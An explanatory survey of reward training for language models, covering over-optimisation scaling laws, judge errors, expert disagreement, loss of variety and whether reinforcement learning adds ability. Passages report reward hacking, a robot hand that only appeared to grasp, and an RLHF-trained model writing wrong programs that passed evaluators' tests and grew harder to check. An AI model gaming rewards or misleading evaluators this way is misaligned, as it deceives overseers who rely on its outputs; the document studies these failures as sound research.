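best-of-n: gain in true quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b how strongly the trend then reverses. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 (invented values), the gains in standard deviations of quality would be:

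| Drafts (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain has vanished at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

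Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose each score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. Noise therefore reduces the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so noise alone doesn't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length stops helping.

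In these experiments, the KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise quality at any given distance from the starting model. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

Dropping the separate reward model, as methods like DPO do, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

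### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Developers can delay the decline by improving the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as reward models grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less from the training because it started from a higher level.

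Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K

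gain in true quality ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part that depends on M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the most one can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with N. If p is 1%, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit only from 2.5 standard deviations to 4.5.

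The theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer, but real reward models are useful because they generalise. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on real networks, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the judges. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then measured the best quality that selection could reach on new prompts with up to 8,192 answers to choose from.

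For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57%. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The trend also held when random errors reversed about a third of the labels. The team did not test it with human judges or with actual reinforcement learning.

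When developers collect the comparisons may matter as much as how many they collect. If they pause during training, ask judges to compare the model's new answers, and fit a new reward model, its scores will again cover the kind of text that the model is producing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), and adding up k of them gives

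total gain = d × (a − b log d + b log k)

Fresh comparisons therefore add b × d × log k to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gain from that round is b × d, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short.

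Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model will probably score badly with the others. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The models usually learn from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share some mistakes that averaging can't remove.

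### Errors that judges miss

All of these remedies help a reward model predict what judges will choose, so they don't help when the judges choose wrongly. Gao and colleagues describe such errors as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiments could not capture because their artificial judge was right by definition. Their example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

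Suppose a model's answers are right 50% of the time, wrong in a way that judges notice 20% of the time, and wrong in a way that judges miss 30% of the time. Training on human judgements can eliminate the errors that judges notice. If the other answers keep their proportions, 62.5% of the model's answers will then be right. But judges will accept all of its wrong answers, up from 60% before training. The model will be more accurate and its remaining errors will be harder to find, even though nobody trained it to deceive.

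*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested for this effect by comparing people's verdicts on a model's outputs with the known right answers, before and after ordinary RLHF. Earlier work had often used rewards designed to be exploited, but the researchers wanted to know whether standard methods cause the problem by themselves. On a programming task, the trained model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had devised. It also made fewer of the common errors that people look for.

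We would expect both changes if training merely filtered out visible mistakes. But the programs also became less readable, which suggests that training favoured code that was harder to check. The researchers call this unintended sophistry, and warn that a method that detects models deliberately trained to mislead people may fail to detect it.

A model optimised on human choices can also show a judge's mild bias nearly every time. Suppose that judges can't tell which of two answers is right, and choose the one that sounds more confident 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the confident answer then scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With Stiennon and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.05, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the confident answer's odds by e^(0.405/0.05), which is about 3,300. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the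 model would end up giving the confident one 99.97% of the time. An equally strong preference for answers that agree with the judge would have the same effect.

More judges would not help here, because a taste that they all share does not average out.

### When experts can't agree

The case for training on judgements is weakest where judging is about as hard as doing the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Nobody can look up the answer, and running both projects to find out would take months.

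The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement among those who reported strong confidence was 68%. Baig and colleagues credit the discussions and the confidence filter together, but the filter seems to account for most of the increase. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but only 65 of the 353 judgements made after discussion were confident.

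Agreement of 53% sounds hopeless, but it may conceal some skill. If every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it independently with probability q, then two researchers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two equally accurate researchers choosing between two options agree 53% of the time, each must be right about 62% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such researchers would be right about 90% of the time, so enough judgements could still produce a useful reward model. This calculation assumes that the researchers' errors are independent. If they all shared a mistaken view of which methods work, they would agree far more often and be no closer to the truth.

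The reasons for disagreement suggest that extra votes would help with only some of it. Using transcripts of the discussions, the team attributed 37% of disagreements to misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about whether a proposal answered the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A vote can show what most researchers expect, but not whether they are right. Where people weigh the same qualities differently, there may be no right answer.

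To build a usable test, the team kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the choices 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to chance. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

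With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals before the discussions, or about six minutes per proposal. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. A low score could therefore mean that the model's judgement is worse than the experts' or that it is better.

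### Helping the judges

If judges miss errors, developers can try to help them find more. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people evaluate quickly and accurately. Saunders and colleagues took up a version of this idea in 2022, using model-written critiques. The judge still decides, but first reads a list of possible faults.

This works only if faults are easier to confirm than to find. A judge may read a long program without noticing that it fails on an empty list, but can quickly check this after reading about it in a critique. In the example above, judges missed the errors in 30% of the model's answers. If critiques exposed the errors in half of these, training could remove those answers too, and 77% of the remaining answers would be right instead of 62.5%.

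The gain shrinks if critiques also persuade judges to reject good answers. If judges rejected 30% of the right answers this way, only 70% of the answers they accepted would be right. A critic that overlooks the same errors as the model it criticises would add nothing. Developers can measure both problems on questions with known answers, but they most need help on tasks without known answers.

Current models might still be useful critics of research proposals even though they are poor judges of them. A model that can't pick the better of two proposals may be able to point out a passage that a human judge has misread, or an earlier paper on the same idea that the judge has missed. Misread passages and missed papers accounted for 26% of the disagreements in *TASTE*. Differences in what researchers expect or value would be much harder for a critique to resolve.

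Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step towards recursive reward modelling, in which models trained with human feedback help people judge the next models. They see it as a way to narrow the gap between what judges choose and what people want, but note that it has theoretical limitations.

### Loss of variety

The arithmetic that amplifies a bias also reduces variety. Suppose 60% of judges prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and the starting model writes each kind half of the time. A model trained to imitate these people's own writing would presumably keep producing both. With a penalty weight of 0.05, preference-based training would leave about one detailed answer in 3,300, even though no judge made a mistake.

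A larger penalty weight preserves more variety. At a weight of 1, the model in this example would write brief answers 60% of the time, matching the judges' preferences. But a weight of 1 also preserves bad answers. If judges preferred an accurate summary to an inaccurate one in 90% of comparisons, the model would still write the inaccurate one 10% of the time. The same weight affects both harmless differences and errors, so developers can't use it to keep the first while removing the second.

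*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers a further explanation, which is that judges like familiar text. To see the effect, suppose that all outputs are equally good, but judges' scores include a small bonus for familiarity, equal to g × log P₀(y), where P₀ is the starting model's probability. (Judges never see this number, but text that the model finds likely will usually also look familiar to them.) Putting this score into the formula for the best trade-off gives

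P\*(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(g × log P₀(y) / β) = P₀(y)^(1 + g/β)

Raising probabilities to a power has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If g equals the penalty weight β, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. In the earlier example of a summary that begins "First date tomorrow, we are", the probability of "going" would rise from 60% to 78%. The model would become more predictable, but no better, because the judges like familiar text.

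The narrowing may help to explain the recognisable style of commercial chatbots. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning on novelists' books largely removed that style. The experiment is only indirect evidence about preference-based training, because the models also differed in other ways.

Reduced variety matters most when people want many different answers, as in fiction or brainstorming. It also weakens later rounds of training, because a judge comparing nearly identical drafts has few differences to base a choice on.

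### Whose judgement counts as better

Every finding that a model writes better than humans depends on who decided what "better" meant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for judges, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers trained the judges to apply the team's definition of a good summary, so the judges mostly stood in for the researchers. When judges are used this way, the designers can overrule any choice they dislike. "Better" then means closer to what the designers would have chosen if they had had time to judge the outputs themselves, and their blind spots limit the result.

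Judges can also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer about a medicine is accurate. Developers should then choose judges for their knowledge and treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. A majority vote makes sense if the judges are usually right. If developers want to know what a community finds offensive, they need a representative sample of its members instead, and the share of people on each side is the information they want.

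Finally, judges can have authority to decide how the system should behave, somewhat like a small legislature. The judges must then be a random or representative group, and the developers must have agreed to follow their decisions. Disagreement among these judges is not a sign of error, so low agreement is not a reason to discard their choices. The idea of a limit also changes, because the judges may decide unwisely but there is no right answer independent of their decision that they could fail to find.

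Stiennon and colleagues accepted that their approach would not suit every task. They wrote that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and people from the affected groups should help to define good behaviour.

An ordinary reward model hides these distinctions because it combines all the choices into one score. If the 40% who prefer detailed answers are mostly students and the 60% who prefer brief ones are mostly professionals, the score shows only that brief answers are preferred overall. If developers hire more professionals and fewer students, the reward model will favour brevity more strongly, and the language model's win rate will rise if the same people judge the test. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separating the questions and choosing judges for each. Pharmacists could decide whether an answer about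 a medicine is accurate, and a representative group of patients could decide whether it is clear and tactful enough.

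## Whether reward training adds ability or brings out what was already there

Suppose a model gets a hard algebra problem wrong before reward training and right afterwards. It may have learned something new. Or it may already have solved the problem once in every fifty attempts, and training made it usually take the approach that works. Researchers call the second case eliciting an ability.

Training has added an ability, in the strict sense, only if the model now solves problems that the model it started from would not solve in any feasible number of attempts. The number has to be feasible because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

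Nearly all the research on this question uses checkable rewards, such as the known answer to a maths problem or the unit tests for a program. These checks take little compute, so researchers can test hundreds of attempts at each problem.

### Success within many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

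1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented example, a model takes a test of 100 problems. Before reward training, it has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems, a 2% chance for another 20, and no chance for the rest. Training raises the 20% chance to 70% but lowers the 2% chance to 0.1%.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 57% | 80% |
| After training | 42% | 60% | 65% |

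Training has more than tripled success on the first try, yet the starting model solves more problems when both get 256 attempts.

The trained model would solve nearly all of those 20 harder problems too if it had a few thousand attempts, so this fall does not prove that it has permanently lost an ability. Failing 256 times in a row also does not prove that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will do so about 8% of the time.

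To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### Evidence that training only elicits

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

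In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps of training more than doubled the success rate on the first try but barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised first-try success by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. With some other training algorithms, pass@256 stayed level or rose very slightly, by at most 0.6 points.

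The starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Some of the starting model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without any working, and found a similar pattern on the 18 that remained. They also read the working behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest problems. It had solved seven of these, and had produced valid reasoning for at least five. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs rarely pass a full set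 of unit tests by luck.

The team also tested a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It did clearly better than its own starting model at every number of attempts. In these tests, imitation expanded what a model could do and reward training did not, the opposite of what one would expect from the ceiling argument. But because the demonstrations came from a stronger model, this result is not evidence that human demonstrations would have done the same.

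### Why unsolved problems teach nothing

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of these results, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a training signal of

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If one attempt in eight is right, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer then gets a signal of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) criticizes standard practice mainly because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum that controls the difficulty of the problems as training proceeds.

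Reward training may still add ability, because a model can learn from problems it sometimes solves and then use what it learned on others. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the long one 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for anyone who can't run a million attempts, the ability to solve the whole problem is new by the strict definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reward training makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and so builds chains of reasoning that the starting model lacked.

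Problem length may therefore explain part of the disagreement. On a three-step problem, the same improvement would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 86%, and it would look like pure elicitation under pass@k.

### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they, like most academic teams, stopped training too early. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that with much longer reward training, a model can find solutions that its starting model does not find even with extensive sampling.

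A companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes such training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which took about 16,000 GPU hours and used 136,000 tasks ranging from competition maths to logic puzzles. Long runs tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow set of answers and stops exploring. To prevent this, the team sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also used a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training so that the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point.

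Scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from correcting a formatting error. The starting model had failed even simple puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, which training soon fixed. On several harder categories of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggest more fine-tuning data as the remedy. The scores are averages rather than pass@k, so they show that long training works well, but not how much of the gain the starting model could have matched with more attempts.

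### Learning to combine skills

Nobody can search all of a large model's pretraining data for hints of a skill. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented skills that no model could have read about. They defined functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc".

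A post on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025) describes an experiment that trained a model in two stages. First, the model saw each function's definition and learned to predict its output. Then the researchers hid the definitions and trained the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model did not learn to combine functions when they rewarded it only on single functions, but adding a small number of two-function problems sharply improved its performance on problems with more functions than it had seen in training. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same kind of problem, with the ordinary log-likelihood loss, did not have this effect.

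The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned to combine string functions did better at Countdown than one that had not, provided it already knew the basic arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues then repeated the pass@k comparison. Given enough attempts, the starting model caught up with the trained one on problems with one function, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and partly caught up on problems with two. On problems with three or more, the trained model stayed far ahead. Yuan's team concludes that the earlier negative results may come mainly from testing on problems the starting model could already solve reasonably often.

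Other experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. When a problem needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the second used the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

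*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models first learned single algebraic operations by fine-tuning, then received reward training on chains of three to five operations. Reward training improved their performance on these chains only when the fine-tuning data had included some chains of two. Without those examples, the models did not improve, although they could do every operation separately.

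A likely reason the results differ is that Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some two-function problems by chance, which gave training something to reward, while the models in *Select and Improve* almost never completed a chain. If so, a model needs some coverage to start learning, but its initial coverage doesn't limit what it can eventually learn.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, supports the view that reward training can add ability. The researchers pretrained a small network on artificial rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reward training, it solved new problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the network on its own successes helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

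This is the best evidence that rewards can add ability in the strict sense, but it comes from artificial tasks. On ordinary maths problems, researchers find that reward training mostly brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising because 23.5% of its individual attempts were right. The paper also finds that short training mostly improves the format of answers, while longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

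### A few decisive words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places where a reward-trained model departs from its starting model. Reward training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's first-try success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the starting model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the starting model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

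The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright" raised its success rate to 13.2%, and this increase was about a third of the whole gain from reward training. The word presumably prompts the long, careful working that often follows such an opening in the model's training text. This part of the gain came from bringing out an ability the starting model already had, because one word was enough to produce it.

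The rest is harder to classify. If training only raised the probability of answers the model was already likely to give, one could get the same effect without training. The team tried this by sampling whole answers with their probabilities raised to the fourth power. This helped a little on an easier benchmark, but on AIME it did no better overall than picking the most likely token at each step. So the trained model's choices contain information that the starting model's ranking lacks.

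The starting model writes 96% of the tokens in the hybrid answers, but that percentage doesn't measure how much training adds. A weak chess player who received a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would still choose most of the moves but would play far better. Each inserted token also changes the text that follows, and the hybrid answers were nearly twice as long as the starting model's.

The hybrid's answers were also more varied than the trained model's. In 16 answers to the same problem, the trained model used about three different openings, while the starting model used nearly 16. Given 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues thus got most of the benefit of reward training with less of the narrowing, but their method has to run both models at every step.

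### From correct answers to preferred ones

Some of these findings should apply to training on human preferences, because both kinds of training follow the same mathematics of reweighting and coverage and both reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Preference training also often seems to bring out ability the model already has, as when ALMA improved by learning which of its own translations were best. Zhao and colleagues expect feedback on a model's current outputs to help mainly with situations it already gets into, but they allow that strong guidance can make hard-to-reach reasoning paths reachable in practice.

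Unlike a pass-or-fail check, comparisons can teach a model something even when all its attempts are bad. If all eight of a model's attempts at a proof fail, the checker gives each of them zero and training stalls. But a judge comparing two bad essays can still say which is better, and the model can learn from that. In principle, preference training could therefore lead a model through small improvements to work it would never have produced at the start.

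In practice the judges' reliability limits how far this can go. A proof checker is as reliable on the ten-thousandth step of training as on the first, but the long runs that gave NVIDIA's model its gains would probably over-optimise a reward model. (Unit tests are less secure than proof checkers, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.)

Pass@k is also hard to apply to tasks like writing a moving short story, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes an exact check, and no such check exists for these tasks. Researchers could ask whether any of 256 stories is better than a given author's, but a judge reading that many would sometimes pick a winner by mistake. The experiments on checkable rewards therefore leave open how often preference training adds ability in the strict sense.

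### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that both human judgements and human demonstrations limit a system. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think that by itself it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They write that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from existing human data.

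Silver and Sutton object to preference training because it usually relies on "prejudgement", their term for people judging an action before seeing its consequences. For example, an expert might judge a new cake recipe by reading it, without tasting the cake. If the recipe looks wrong to the expert but the cake tastes wonderful, training on the expert's opinion will steer the model away from it. Silver and Sutton say this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" at the level of what judges can appreciate in advance.

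In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose rewards that measure consequences, such as a student's exam results for a language tutor or the strength of a new material. Human reports can also serve as rewards if they describe an effect, such as how a cake tasted. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only experiments could correct it.

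The best-known evidence that reward training can add ability comes from Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Silver and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

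The score exaggerates the harm done by human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method. AlphaGo Master, which shared these improvements but started from human games, lost to a larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used some features that people had designed, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the games. Starting from human data was perhaps a handicap, but it didn't limit AlphaGo to human ability once the program could learn from winning and losing. The original version had learned from human games and still beat Lee.

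In a cleaner test of imitation from the same paper, the team trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day of training.

### The missing score

A Go program can start with random moves and learn from every game, because every game ends with a winner. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a valid proof or a good business plan, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Yue and colleagues make the related point that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program. Pretraining on human text makes it feasible to find good answers, but it may also keep the model close to the kinds of reasoning it has read.

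Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing programs never moved from problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. *SARL* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models as a "bottleneck of verifiability". Silver and Sutton respond that the world is full of measurable signals, and that a system could learn which combination of them serves a user's goal, using occasional feedback to correct mistakes. For a fitness goal, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

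This reduces the need for human judgement, but somebody must still decide that those signals represent fitness. A system that pursues them hard enough may find ways to improve the numbers without improving the user's health. Some consequences also take much longer to assess than others. A tutor's students get their exam results within months, while the effects of a policy to reduce global warming may not be clear for decades.

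Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to take the idea further. The London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the plan as "no pre-training, no human data". Sutton has cofounded another company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. If Ineffable succeeds, it will show that human data is unnecessary. To show that human data limits a system, it would also have to outperform systems that start from human text and then learn from rewards.

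### Theorems that nobody had proved

Such mixed systems have done well in mathematics. Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems had known solutions.

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that had no known solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) credits the proof to Alpöge and the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).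 On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

These proofs were not in the combined knowledge of the people whose writing the models were trained on. They show that a system that starts from human text can reach a result that no person had reached.

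We can't tell from these results which stage of training made them possible. Pretraining gave the models most of the mathematics they know, and reward training may have taught them to combine it or only made them more reliable at each step. That added reliability could be enough for a model to finish a proof thousands of steps long that it would otherwise never complete. People also contributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

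The number of attempts matters too. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. When a computer can check proofs, a model that succeeds only once in thousands of attempts can still settle a famous problem. To find out what reward training contributed, someone would have to give the model's pretrained version the same tools, guidance and number of attempts, and see whether it ever found the proof.

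## When demonstrations serve better and when comparisons do

Most tasks have no proof checker, so developers who want better answers have to pay people to write answers, judge them, or both. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and this order became standard. LIMA, a 2023 model, used only about a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) cites LIMA as evidence that fine-tuning is a "format teacher". On this view, the demonstrations show the model what sort of answer to give, and the content comes from pretraining.

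If that is right, a model should need some demonstrations early on and get less out of each additional one.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this with more than 1,000 training runs. They gave models between 100 and 20,000 examples for each of four tasks, and varied the share that were demonstrations from none to all. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO.

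With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, especially in school mathematics. The pretrained model often answered a problem without showing any working, and DPO penalises large departures from the starting model. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations largely solved this, and improved results on school mathematics benchmarks by 15% to 20%. But even the best mixture produced a model only modestly better at mathematics than one trained on demonstrations alone.

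The summarisation results probably overstate the advantage of comparisons, because the demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries. But the comparisons all came from fixed datasets, so they didn't address the mistakes of the model being trained.

The exact split may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, the splits that came within 10% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. That tolerance is generous, since a score of 72% counts as near-optimal when the best is 80%. The team also scored summaries by their overlap with human references, which favours imitation.

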